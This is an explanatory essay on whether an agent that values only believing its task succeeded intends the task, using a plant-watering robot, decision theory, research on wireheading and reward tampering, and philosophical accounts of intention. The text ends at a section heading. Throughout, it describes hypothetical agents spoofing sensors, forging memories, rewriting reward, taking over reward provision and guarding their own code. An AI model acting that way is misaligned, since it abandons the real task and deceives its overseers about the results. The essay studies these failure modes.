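# Whether an agent that values only believing its task succeeded pursues the task or the reward signal

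## Three things an agent might be after

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on its values and beliefs. An agent might do a task because it values the result, or because it values only its own later belief that it got the result. If it learns from scores, it might instead value its reward signal, the score it receives for its actions. Doing the task usually achieves all three, so an observer often cannot tell which one the agent is after. The difference appears when the agent finds a way to get the belief or the score without doing the task.

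Philosophers and computer scientists have had two disputes about such agents. One concerns an imaginary agent that, by definition, values only the belief that its task succeeded. The question is whether this agent intends to do the task or is indifferent to it. The other dispute concerns real systems, including language models, whose makers train them on scores and cannot simply look up what the systems have come to value.

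### A robot, some plants and a sensor

The owner of a household robot asks it to water the plants on a windowsill. A moisture sensor in the soil sends the robot a reading, and a small program turns the reading into a score, 1 for wet soil and 0 for dry. By evening the robot holds some belief about whether it watered the plants. Laid end to end, the pieces make a causal chain:

watered plants → sensor reading → score → success belief

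The task is the watered plants, the reward signal is the score, and the success belief is the robot's later belief that it did the task. This chain is incomplete because the score is only part of the robot's evidence. The robot also has a camera and remembers how it spent the afternoon, so there are also arrows to the belief from the plants and from the robot's own acts that bypass the score.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use "reward process" to mean the machinery that produces the score. It typically consists of a mechanism for collecting sensor data and a reward function that converts the data into a number, sometimes with a way for the user to update that function. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the agent to complete the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the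 agent receives. The two can diverge at different points in the process. The robot might rewrite the scoring program so that it always outputs 1, or it might wrap a wet cloth round the sensor so that the unaltered program works from a false reading. Everitt and colleagues' example of a false reading is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, which makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

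A bypass is any way to get the score or the belief without doing the task. Taking direct control of the reward signal instead of earning it is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

Everitt and Hutter's earlier *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts the gap into one equation. Let $u$ be the true worth of the situation to the person who set the task. The agent never receives $u$. It receives

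$$r = d(u),$$

where $d$ is a "self-delusion function" that stands for whatever the agent has done to the signal on its way. While the robot leaves the sensor alone, $d$ returns whatever goes into it. With the wet cloth in place, $d$ returns 1 for any $u$ at all.

### How an agent chooses, and how it learns

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what will follow from an act, it has to weight those numbers by probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the expected utility of an act $A$ as

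$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$ and $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent does $A$. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.6. A walker who takes an umbrella stays dry but encumbered, worth 5 either way. Without the umbrella the walker gets wet in the rain (worth 0) or walks dry and free (worth 10), which comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take the umbrella. Many decision theorists read these probabilities as credences, that is, degrees of belief from 0 to 1.

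Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness, which would make it a fact about a person's mind. Most decision theorists today take it to measure preference, and a preference can be about almost anything. A parent, for example, may prefer dying to letting a child die. So the formula doesn't specify whether an agent assigns utility to plants, beliefs or scores.

Reinforcement learning produces an agent without anyone writing down a utility function for it. The agent acts and receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks an act in each situation) so that acts that led to high reward become more likely. A robot that began by bumping around the kitchen may, after enough rounds, carry water to the windowsill every time. Textbooks commonly describe such an agent as having the sole objective of maximizing reward. That fairly describes what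 the procedure selects for, but whether the trained robot itself has any such objective is a separate question, and it is central to much of the dispute about trained agents.

### Three agents and four outcomes

A task-valuing agent ranks outcomes by whether the task is done, whatever it will later believe. A belief-targeting agent ranks them only by whether it will later believe the task is done. A signal-valuing agent ranks them only by the score it receives. The table gives a concrete case of each outcome, with a 1 for each agent that ranks it at the top and a 0 for each that ranks it at the bottom.

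| Outcome | Case | Task-valuing | Belief-targeting | Values the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task done and believed | The robot waters the plants and everything works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Done but not believed | The robot waters the plants, but a faulty sensor reads "dry" and convinces it that it missed the pots | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not done but believed | The robot's tank was empty without its noticing, and the sensor has jammed at "wet" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
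| Neither | The robot wraps a wet cloth round the sensor and remembers doing so | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The task and belief columns hold for any case that fits the row. The last column depends on the case, because task and belief together don't determine the score. If the robot had sat in its charging dock, the bottom row would still be a case where the task isn't done and the robot doesn't believe it is, but the agent that values the signal would also rank it last. The table also treats belief as all or nothing. If belief comes in degrees, an agent that values believing it succeeded would rather end the day 95 percent sure of success than 60 percent sure, whether or not it succeeded.

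The bottom row is important because writers on this subject often confuse the score with the belief. A robot that knows it spoofed the sensor has a score of 1 but does not believe that it watered anything. Conversely, if the sensor's battery dies while the camera shows wet soil, the robot believes it succeeded but doesn't get the score.

Ring and Orseau noticed the same split in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), where they gave several idealized agents a "delusion box", a device for rewriting their own inputs. An agent that maximizes reward can fake the reward part of its input and still receive true information about everything else. An agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations has to replace the observations themselves, so it can no longer see the world accurately. An agent that fakes a belief likewise has to corrupt the evidence it would otherwise rely on.

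Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid world. An agent earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of that area. The agent can also visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view. The reward function counts the fakes, so the agent earns the most reward by filling its view with them and walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues then consider Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead of from its raw view. An agent that has to predict what it will see once the fakes are removed has reason to keep track of the real diamonds. A reward function based on those beliefs gives no reward for the fakes, provided that it interprets the beliefs accurately and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. This could not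 work if belief and signal were the same thing. The design also changes the order of the chain, because the belief now comes before the score and determines it.

Tomasik (2015) similarly distinguishes simple learners that optimize raw input from more sophisticated agents with goals "defined relative to beliefs about the external world". The quoted phrase could be misread, because every agent that plans, including a task-valuing one, uses its beliefs to judge what an act will bring about. Only the belief-targeting agent has a future belief as its goal.

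### The same robot with three sets of values

Suppose watering works nine times in ten, and a robot that leaves its sensor and memory alone will believe the truth about the result. The robot could instead put the wet cloth on the sensor, or put the cloth on and then overwrite its memory with a record of having watered the plants.

Watering has an expected utility of 0.9 for all three agents. The cloth alone is worth 1 to the signal-valuing agent and 0 to the other two. The cloth with the false memory is worth 1 to the belief-targeting agent but still 0 to the task-valuing agent. So the task-valuing agent waters the plants, the belief-targeting agent uses the cloth and forges its memory, and the signal-valuing agent uses the cloth with or without the false memory.

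The belief-targeting robot knows when it makes this choice that the plants will stay dry. JGWeissman (2010), in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the two designs differ little in code. Both programs contain the same function for computing the utility of a state of the universe. One picks the act whose expected results the function scores highest now, while the other picks the act after which it expects the function to return the highest value later. Suppose option A produces a state worth $u_{TA}$ but a false belief in a state worth $u_{FA}$, and option B really produces a state worth $u_B$, with $u_{TA} < u_B < u_{FA}$. The program that scores results now takes B. The program that predicts its own later calculation takes A, although it can foresee the worse state. JGWeissman calls this wireheading too, so the word in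 its wider use covers false beliefs as well as captured scores.

### Ends, means and intention

An end is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a means is something it wants only for what it brings about, such as an umbrella for staying dry. For the task-valuing robot, the watered plants are an end. The belief-targeting robot's only end is the belief. If watering is its best way to get that belief, it will fill the can and cross the kitchen exactly as the task-valuing robot does. It remains open whether the wet soil is then a means the robot aims at or something that happens without the robot aiming at it.

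That is a question about intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future (planning to finish an article by the end of the month), acting intentionally (typing these words on purpose), and the intention with which someone acts (typing in order to write an introductory sentence). The dispute about the robot concerns the third, the aim that explains why it is tipping the can.

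In the philosophy of criminal law, R. A. Duff's chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* distinguishes the effects an agent acts to bring about from side-effects the agent merely expects. An intended effect is at least part of the agent's reason for acting, and the action at least partly fails if that effect does not occur. The action's success does not depend on whether an expected side-effect occurs. Both sides can accept that the robot expects wet soil and still disagree about whether dry soil would mean that its action had failed.

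### The question in its two forms

If an agent values only its later belief that the task succeeded, and it does the task, does it intend the task? The case stipulates the agent's values, so the answer depends on what intention is and on what ways the agent has, and knows about, to get that belief without doing the task.

Developers can see what a trained agent does and how the grader, the person or program that scores its output, has scored it, but they don't know what the agent values. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model pursuing the grader's judgment and a model pursuing the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide what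 it does. A robot that carried water to plants out of fixed habit, with no idea that a score exists, could earn perfect marks without being reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly than valuing the signal. They include terminal reward-seekers, which treat reward or the grader's approval as an end, and instrumental ones, which pursue approval to protect something else, as a robot might chase a high score so that its owner does not reprogram it. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, so the same model may seek reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

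For the agent with stipulated values there are four main answers:

- The agent does not intend the task, because it would count its action a complete success if the belief came without the task.
- It does intend the task, as a means to the belief, which is a reading that the causal definition of intention in Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, can support.
- The choice between those descriptions makes no practical difference so long as the agent has no bypass worth taking.
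- The contrast is empty, because every agent, people included, cares only about its own beliefs.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced trained agent may conclude that what people wanted was for the reward to be sent, since no observation could refute this, and so take over sending it. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues instead that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. Højmark and colleagues treat valuing reward as a matter of degree, to be measured by changing what a model believes its grader rewards and seeing whether its behavior follows.

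## The case that the agent does not intend the task

Suppose the belief-targeting robot waters the plants in the ordinary way, with a working sensor and an honest memory. There is a short argument that it still does not intend to water them:

1. An agent intends a result only if its act would be a failure without that result, by the standard the agent holds when it acts.
2. A belief-targeting agent's only standard is its own later belief. If the task fails and the belief holds anyway, the agent has lost nothing by that standard.
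3. So a belief-targeting agent does not intend the task.

The second premise seems to restate what the agent values. The first needs a defence, which comes from the philosophy of criminal law.

### The test of failure

Duff, in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), separates intended effects from expected side-effects with a "test of failure". He imagines failing an essay by Pat, a student who has annoyed him all term, expecting the grade to hurt her and welcoming that. Suppose Pat shrugs it off. If he would then think he had failed, he was trying to hurt her. If he would still think he had succeeded, because the essay got the grade it deserved, then hurting her was only a side-effect that he expected and would have welcomed. An agent can therefore want and foresee a result without intending it.

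The test also applies to harder cases. Mrs Hyam, the defendant in an English murder case, set fire to Mrs Booth's house to frighten her into leaving town. She foresaw that death or injury was likely, but she would have achieved her aim if the fire had frightened Mrs Booth into leaving and hurt nobody. Duff therefore concludes that she intended the fire and the fright but not death or injury.

The test rests on Duff's account of acting in order to bring about a result, which requires two things of the agent. It would not act as it does unless it wanted the result and believed that the act might produce it. And if it saw another act that would produce the result much more efficiently, it would do that instead.

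We can test both conditions on the robot. If it were offered a hose that would soak the soil more reliably than the watering can, but would also break the sensor and erase its memory of the afternoon, using the hose would leave it convinced that the plants were dry. A robot that values the task would still use the hose, while one that values only believing the task succeeded would use the can, because it chooses based on what it will believe, even when that belief doesn't match the state of the soil.

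This argument depends on the agent valuing only the belief that its task succeeded. Duff considers someone who returns a lost wallet to get a reward, but who would return it even after learning that there was no reward. He explains that this person has two desires, either of which would be enough to make them return it. A robot that wanted wet plants as well as the belief that its task had succeeded would also have two desires, so the argument would not apply to it.

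### When the agent judges its failure

Duff words the test in two ways. He first asks whether the agent would regard the action as a failure once the result had failed to appear, and later whether the missing result would make the action a failure "in her eyes at the time of her action". The difference matters little for Pat's essay but a great deal for an agent that may end up deceived.

In the example of the empty tank and the jammed sensor, the belief-targeting robot regards the afternoon as a success that evening. A task-valuing robot in the same position makes the same mistake. If this judgment showed that a robot had not intended to water the plants, then the task-valuing robot would not have intended to either, although watered plants are all it values. If the sensor works and both robots find dry soil, both regard the afternoon as a failure. A robot's judgment of the afternoon therefore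 reflects what it has found out, and we cannot use it to tell which of the two sets of values the robot has.

The robots' verdicts at the time of action can distinguish them. Suppose each robot, while tipping the watering can, is told about a possible evening on which the soil is dry but it believes the soil is wet. The task-valuing robot ranks that evening as a failure, though it knows it would never notice, while the belief-targeting robot ranks it as a success. Premise 1 has to use the verdict at the time of action, so "in her eyes" has to refer to what the agent values and expects as it acts.

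Some artificial agents cannot consider a hypothetical outcome, which makes it hard to apply Duff's test of whether an agent would regard its action as a failure if a given result did not follow. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) apply the test to "model-free" agents, which learn by trial and error and select an act for each situation without predicting what will follow. Such an agent has no view of the consequences from which to judge its action a failure. Ashton and Franklin suggest looking for something like disappointment in agents that have a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. That might make the test usable, but a drop in expected reward is evidence about the reward signal and wouldn't tell an investigator whether the agent was pursuing the belief that its task had succeeded.

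### The delusion box

The strongest formal support for the argument comes from Ring and Orseau's work on the delusion box. They modelled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every computable environment it might be in. Each of their agents takes the action with the highest expected sum of future utilities, given its history of actions and observations. The agents differ only in what gives them utility and in how they weight the future.

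The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. One round goes as follows:

1. The agent outputs an action with two parts, an ordinary act and a program $d$ for the box.
2. The world receives the ordinary act and returns an observation $o^e$.
3. The box runs the program on that observation, giving $o = d(o^e)$.
4. The agent receives $o$ and never sees $o^e$, unless the program passes it through unchanged.

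At the start, the program passes everything through. For the watering robot, the ordinary act might be tipping the can, while the program replaces whatever the camera and the sensor report with a picture and a reading of wet soil. The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored long enough to assign the box's existence a probability, $P(DB)$, as high as each argument requires.

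Four agents have access to the box. In the table, $h$ is the agent's history so far, and $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all the environments that fit that history.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation, between 0 and 1 | Sets the reward to 1 for good |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0, with the value halved for each step of delay | Feeds itself the shortest run of observations that meets the goal |
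| Prediction-seeking | 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | Feeds itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, counted at a single distant step, so that it gains by ruling environments out | Does not use it consistently |

The reward-seeking agent in the table is the one that Ring and Orseau call the reinforcement-learning agent. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from acting honestly in a world that has a box. If it uses the box, it can expect at least $P(DB)$, since the box pays 1 whenever it exists. If it doesn't, it can expect at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + (1 - P(DB))$, and that is generous, because it assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

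$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

A robot that earns 0.9 on average by watering will switch by the time it is about 91 percent sure of the box. One that earns only 0.5 will switch by the time it is 67 percent sure.

Each step of delay halves the value of the goal-seeking agent's goal. Suppose the box can produce a satisfying run of observations in $n$ steps, while the honest route takes $l$ steps. The agent will use the box if $P(DB) > 2^{\,n-l}$. If the box takes one step and watering the plants takes five, any probability above 1/16 is enough. The agent cheats only because the box is quicker, so if both routes take equally long, the threshold rises to 1 and the argument gives it no reason to prefer the box.

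The prediction-seeking agent makes mistakes while it learns to predict the real world. The less probable an agent initially considers an environment, the more errors it makes in learning it. Many possible environments contain a box, so the agent can learn that the box exists with fewer errors than it would need to learn exactly which environment it is in. Once it has learned about the box, it uses it to replace the world's output with a sequence it can predict.

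The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, wants observations that it did not predict. Anything it tells the box to display comes from its own program and reveals nothing more about the world behind the box. However long it uses the box, it cannot tell which of the many environments containing one it is in, so it has to look at the world to narrow them down. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds two conditions to this argument. The agent must be unable to predict its environment, and the box must be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability, because such noise might keep surprising the agent indefinitely.

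Ring and Orseau mostly offer these results as "statements" with "arguments", and they say the label is deliberate. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise describes the arguments about the first three agents in the table as incomplete proofs presented in a formal style. The inequality for the reward-seeking agent is easy to check by hand, given its assumptions. The result for the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker than the table suggests, because the argument covers only an ideal version that already knows which environment it is in. Ring and Orseau expect that a version that has to learn this would behave the same way, but they don't show it.

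Their account of the cheating agents is close to premise 2. When an agent reprograms the hardware that hands out its reward, they write, "From the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job". They conclude that every agent except the knowledge-seeking one is "not inherently interested in the environment". In Duff's terms, the reward-seeking agent would not regard its use of the box as a failure even if the soil were dry.

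In the same paper, Ring and Orseau consider agents that can die, in the sense that the environment can overwrite their code. In a simple case, the reward-seeking agent's code either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to 0. The best policy for this agent is then the same as for an agent that values only the preservation of its own code. It still acts in the world, but it does so to protect the arrangement that gives it reward and no longer pursues the original task. Ring and Orseau are less sure about the goal-seeking agent. It might find somewhere safe and use the box there, or it might pursue its goal honestly if that isn't too dangerous.

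### The chess player and the label

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with an agent that plays chess for a reward of 1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win. A sufficiently intelligent one realizes that it can alter its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. They write the value that this agent places on an act $a$ as

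$$V^{RL}(a) = \sum_{s,r} B(s \mid a)\,B(r \mid s)\,r,$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the agent's probability that the act leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is its probability of observing reward $r$ in that state. The chessboard is part of $s$, so it affects the value of an act only through the reward the agent expects to see. Suppose that the agent has an 80 percent chance of winning and otherwise loses. Honest play is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Altering the sensors is worth 1 if the agent is certain that it will work.

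The weak player and the strong player have the same values but differ in what they know how to do. This is perhaps the most persuasive part of the example, since it suggests that winning was never the weak player's ultimate goal, even when it was playing as hard as it could.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, combining five situations with four settings of the reward sensor. One setting showed the true reward, one reversed its sign, and the other two fixed it at −3 or at 3, the maximum. The reward-maximizing agent always chose a state with the reward fixed at 3. It could move directly to any state and knew what the sensor would show there, so the simulation confirms the algebra but is little evidence about systems that have to learn. Everitt and Hutter proved that, unlike the reward-maximizing agent, an agent whose utility depends only on the world, excluding the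 state of its own sensors, gains nothing by deluding itself.

One can picture the reward maximizer as a person who wants their acts to be called right and doesn't care what makes acts right. The picture borrows from a debate in moral philosophy about a less extreme person, who wants to do whatever is right. Michael Smith argued that if moral judgments don't motivate people by themselves, a good person must be moved by a standing desire of this kind. He called such a desire a fetish and thought this account misdescribes good people, who help someone in need because they care about that person. Lillehammer (1997) replied that a concern to do what is right, under that description, is not fetishism. The matter is still in dispute, and Bosco (2025) questions whether Smith's charge is as damaging as he thought.

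The reward maximizer is worse than Smith's fetishist. The fetishist wants to do what is actually right, and so would gain nothing by bribing a judge to call a theft right, but the reward maximizer would offer the bribe. A robot like the fetishist would want to do whatever its owner asked, without caring about plants in particular. It would still value the task, so it would have no reason to put a wet cloth on the sensor. The reward maximizer is therefore comparable only to a person who wants their acts to be called right, whether or not they are.

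It fits the belief-targeting agent less well. That agent is more like a person who wants to go to bed convinced that they acted rightly, and a label they remember buying would not convince them.

### Rewards, observations and beliefs

None of the agents in the formal results values the belief that it succeeded. The chess player and the reward-seeking agent with the delusion box both value reward. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, notes that the box is a precise analogue of the rats' wire only for reward-seeking agents, since the others have no reward signal. The goal-seeking agent values a pattern of observations, and the prediction-seeking agent values a match between its predictions and its observations. The knowledge-seeking agent comes closest to valuing a state of belief, because its utility measures how far it has narrowed down the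 possibilities. But that utility can be high even if the agent has learned that its task failed.

The goal-seeking agent is easy to mistake for a belief-targeting one, but its utility depends only on its observations. Its history records its own actions, including every program it sent to the box, so it may have all the evidence it needs that those observations are fake, and it still gets its utility. A belief-targeting agent with the same history would not be convinced by the observations, because it would remember spoofing its senses.

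To work on that agent, the box would have to alter memories or reasoning as well as observations. Ring and Orseau did not model such a box, so their results support the case about beliefs only by analogy.

### An end, and perhaps a means

Premise 2 compares wet soil with dry soil while holding fixed the robot's belief that it succeeded. This comparison is enough to show that wet soil is not one of the robot's ends.

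Premise 1, by contrast, concerns whether the act would fail if the soil stayed dry, and it doesn't stipulate that the robot would believe otherwise. Suppose the robot, as it tips the can, expects to end the day convinced of success with probability 0.95 if the soil gets wet and 0.05 if it doesn't. Dry soil is not itself a loss to the robot, but it would very probably keep the robot from being convinced, so when the robot acts, it has good reason to think that its act will fail if the soil stays dry.

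Duff faced the same difficulty in another case. Someone pretending to be a poor widow sends Pat a begging letter, and Pat sees through the lie but sends money anyway. Duff holds that the test must use the sender's beliefs on posting the letter. The sender thought then that the money would come only if Pat was fooled, and therefore intended to fool her as a means of getting it. Duff added the words about the time of action for this reason. Without them, the fact that the sender got the money could suggest that the failed deception was no failure and that the sender never intended to deceive Pat, which Duff calls absurd. Premise 1 cannot distinguish the two robots without those words, but they also make it possible to argue that the belief-targeting robot intends to water the plants.

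A patient who has a painful operation plainly intends to have it, even though they want only to be cured and would be delighted if the illness went away without surgery. By the reasoning of premise 2, the patient loses nothing if the cure comes without the operation. The original argument is therefore too broad, because it would imply that the patient doesn't intend to have the operation.

The argument supports only the narrower conclusion that a belief-targeting agent does not intend the task as an end. The agent may still intend the task as a means, if it acts because it expects wet soil to produce the belief. Or the wet soil may be more like Pat's hurt feelings, something the robot expects but does not need for its plan.

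## The case that the agent intends the task as a means

Duff tests whether an agent intends a result by asking whether the act would have failed if the result had not appeared. A second test is whether the agent would still act if the result were going to appear anyway. If the belief-targeting robot learns that a neighbour is about to water the plants, and that its sensor and camera will report the wet soil as usual, it no longer has any reason to fill the can. By this second test, the robot was trying to get the soil wet, though it cared about wet soil only because of the belief that would follow.

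### Guaranteeing the result

Ward and colleagues turn this test into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an act if some other act would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In their example, Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

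The definition does not count side-effects as intended. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurance money were certain to arrive anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

Means, however, count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, run the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off too soon. It could skip any of these steps that was sure to happen without its help, so it intends all of them, even though it values them only as ways to get the coffee. Wet soil is a means for the belief-targeting robot in the same way that the beans are for this one.

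This short definition fails for agents that act for several reasons at once. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, imagine Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Neither death passes the test alone, though he clearly intends both. The solution is to apply the test to a set of outcomes, all guaranteed together. If both deaths were certain anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb. The set must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would be enough to remove his reason to act. Otherwise one could add the plates broken by the bomb to the set and conclude that Louis intended to break them.

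Ward and colleagues build their formal condition on this work. In their terms a setting fixes everything that chance decides, such as whether the sensor works that day. Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows. The agent intentionally causes an outcome of the variable $O$ in a given setting if there is a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$, a choice $W$ of settings in which to guarantee each of them (including the given setting for $O$), and an alternative policy $\hat\pi$, such that

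$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right],$$

and no smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ satisfies the inequality. The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the settings $W$, the variables in $Y$ took the values that $\pi$ would have given them. The alternative has to come from a "reference set" of policies that the agent could have followed instead. The model of causes and chances is the agent's own, so a robot whose tank is empty without its noticing can still intend to wet the soil.

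Anything that depends on the variables in $Y$ still follows from their guaranteed values as usual, which is why the condition gives a different answer from the argument against intention. Premise 2 of that argument held the robot's belief fixed and let the soil vary, whereas the condition fixes the soil and lets the belief follow from it. The value of the belief therefore counts in favour of the wet soil that would produce it.

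### A robot that can pay for the belief

Suppose the belief-targeting robot gains 10 units of utility from believing the plants are watered. It loses 2 units by watering them, which always works, and none by idling in its dock. It can also spoof its sensor and camera and erase all memory of having done so, losing $c$ units. A task-valuing robot has the same options and losses, but it gains the 10 units from the plants being watered.

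| Act | Soil | Later belief | Worth to the belief-targeting robot | Worth to the task-valuing robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Wet | Wet | 8 | 8 |
| Idle | Dry | Dry | 0 | 0 |
| Spoof | Dry | Wet | $10 - c$ | $-c$ |

At $c = 3$ the belief-targeting robot waters the plants, because 8 beats the 7 it would get from spoofing. To test whether it intends the wet soil, we can ask how well it would do by idling if wet soil were guaranteed. Its sensor and camera work, so it would end the day convinced without doing anything, and get 10. Since 10 is at least as good as 8, the inequality holds. With no guarantee, the best alternative is worth only 7, so the set containing just the wet soil is minimal, and the robot intends to wet the soil. It also intends the belief, because guaranteeing the belief would likewise raise idling to 10. The definition doesn't distinguish which outcome is the end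 and which is the means.

At $c = 1$ the robot spoofs, because that yields 9 instead of 8. It still intends the belief, but wet soil is no longer a means to it. Nor does it intend to leave the soil dry, since guaranteeing dry soil would not make idling more attractive. The switch comes at $c = 2$, where $10 - c = 8$. The task-valuing robot never spoofs, whatever the value of $c$, because spoofing gains it nothing and idling has no penalty.

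The belief in this example is that the soil is wet, no matter who watered it. A robot that wanted to believe it had watered the soil itself would gain nothing if a neighbour did it, since the robot would remember sitting in its dock. For that robot, wet soil would pass the test only together with a memory of having watered.

### Guaranteeing the belief

To find out which of the two robots is in the kitchen, one can guarantee that it will believe the soil is wet. Watering the plants for it would not distinguish them, because both robots would stop work. If each robot is told that tonight it will be convinced that the soil is wet, whatever it does and whatever happens to the plants, then with $c = 3$ they respond as follows.

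| Guarantee | Belief-targeting robot | Task-valuing robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waters (8, against 7 for spoofing) | Waters (8, against 0 for idling) |
| Wet soil | Idles (10, against 8 for watering) | Idles (10, against 8 for watering) |
| Later belief that the soil is wet | Idles (10, against 8 for watering) | Waters (8, against 0 for idling) |

This test would be awkward to run on a real robot, because a robot that remembered in the evening that someone had arranged its belief in advance would have good reason to doubt that belief. The arrangement would also have to erase the robot's memory of the announcement, as the spoof erases the memory of the spoofing.

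Guaranteeing the belief also cannot distinguish the task-valuing robot from one that values its score. If cheating the sensor carries a penalty of 3 for the signal-valuing robot too, it waters when nothing is guaranteed and keeps watering when only the belief is guaranteed, because its score still depends on the soil. Guaranteeing a score of 1 would distinguish it, because it would then idle while the other two robots kept watering, provided that the belief-targeting robot's camera and memory still gave it accurate information about the soil.

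The formal condition's use of settings has an odd consequence. Suppose the belief-targeting robot thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a fault will make its instruments report wet soil whether or not the soil is wet. On an evening when the fault occurs, wetting the soil adds nothing to the robot's utility, so a minimal $W$ leaves that evening out. Under the condition, the robot then doesn't intentionally wet the soil that evening, even though it tips the can with the same beliefs and goals as on any other evening. The task-valuing robot, which gains from wet soil every time, can wet it intentionally on the same evening. It seems wrong for an account of an agent's aims to depend on a fault that the agent doesn't know has occurred.

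### What the definition corrects

Ward and colleagues add the settings to fix a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which defines two kinds of intention. An agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a minimal set that passes the guarantee test. It intends to bring about a particular value of that variable if it also thinks the value is possible and no other possible value has a higher expected utility.

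This works well for a surgical robot that operates on a patient who has a small chance of surviving surgery and no chance without it. The robot intended to affect whether the patient lived, and survival was the better of the two outcomes, so if the patient dies, the robot did not intend the death.

The earlier definition fails when luck can produce a better outcome than the agent can. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender algorithm that gains utility when a user keeps watching. The user watches anything addictive and anything that suits their taste, but sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't put the user to sleep, but this is the best outcome it considers possible. By the earlier definition, it therefore intends the user to "watch" while asleep and doesn't intend the ordinary watching that explains its choice of videos. Under the new condition, it intends the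 ordinary watching and not the "watching" while asleep. Ward and colleagues also prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intend something it believes it has no influence over.

Another difficulty is that what someone intends can depend on which alternative the choice is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone choosing between two jobs that both pay $1,000. The one he takes will impress his girlfriend, and the other would have pleased his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money either way.

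The robot's case changes in the same way. If $c = 3$ and spoofing is the only alternative in the reference set, the robot gets its belief whichever act it chooses. Guaranteeing either the wet soil or the belief leaves watering at 8 and spoofing at 7, so neither passes the test. The robot waters only because the act itself reduces its utility by 1 less than spoofing would. The conclusion that it intends the task therefore depends on including idling among the alternatives. Including it is reasonable, since Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner regard doing nothing as a natural default, but they accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

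A different problem arises when an agent values both a means and its end. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies for good grades, which will get her a job, and she values both. Guaranteeing the grades also secures the job, so the grades alone form a minimal set, and by the definition she doesn't intend to get the job. The same would happen with a robot that assigned a value of 5 to wet soil and 5 to believing that the soil was wet. It would count as intending the wet soil but not the belief, even though either would have been reason enough to water. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable to the model, the student's sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values in the grades from what the grades lead to. For the robot, the extra variable could be the health of the plants. A robot that values only the belief doesn't need the extra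 variable, because it wouldn't water if the belief alone were guaranteed.

### The path from act to utility

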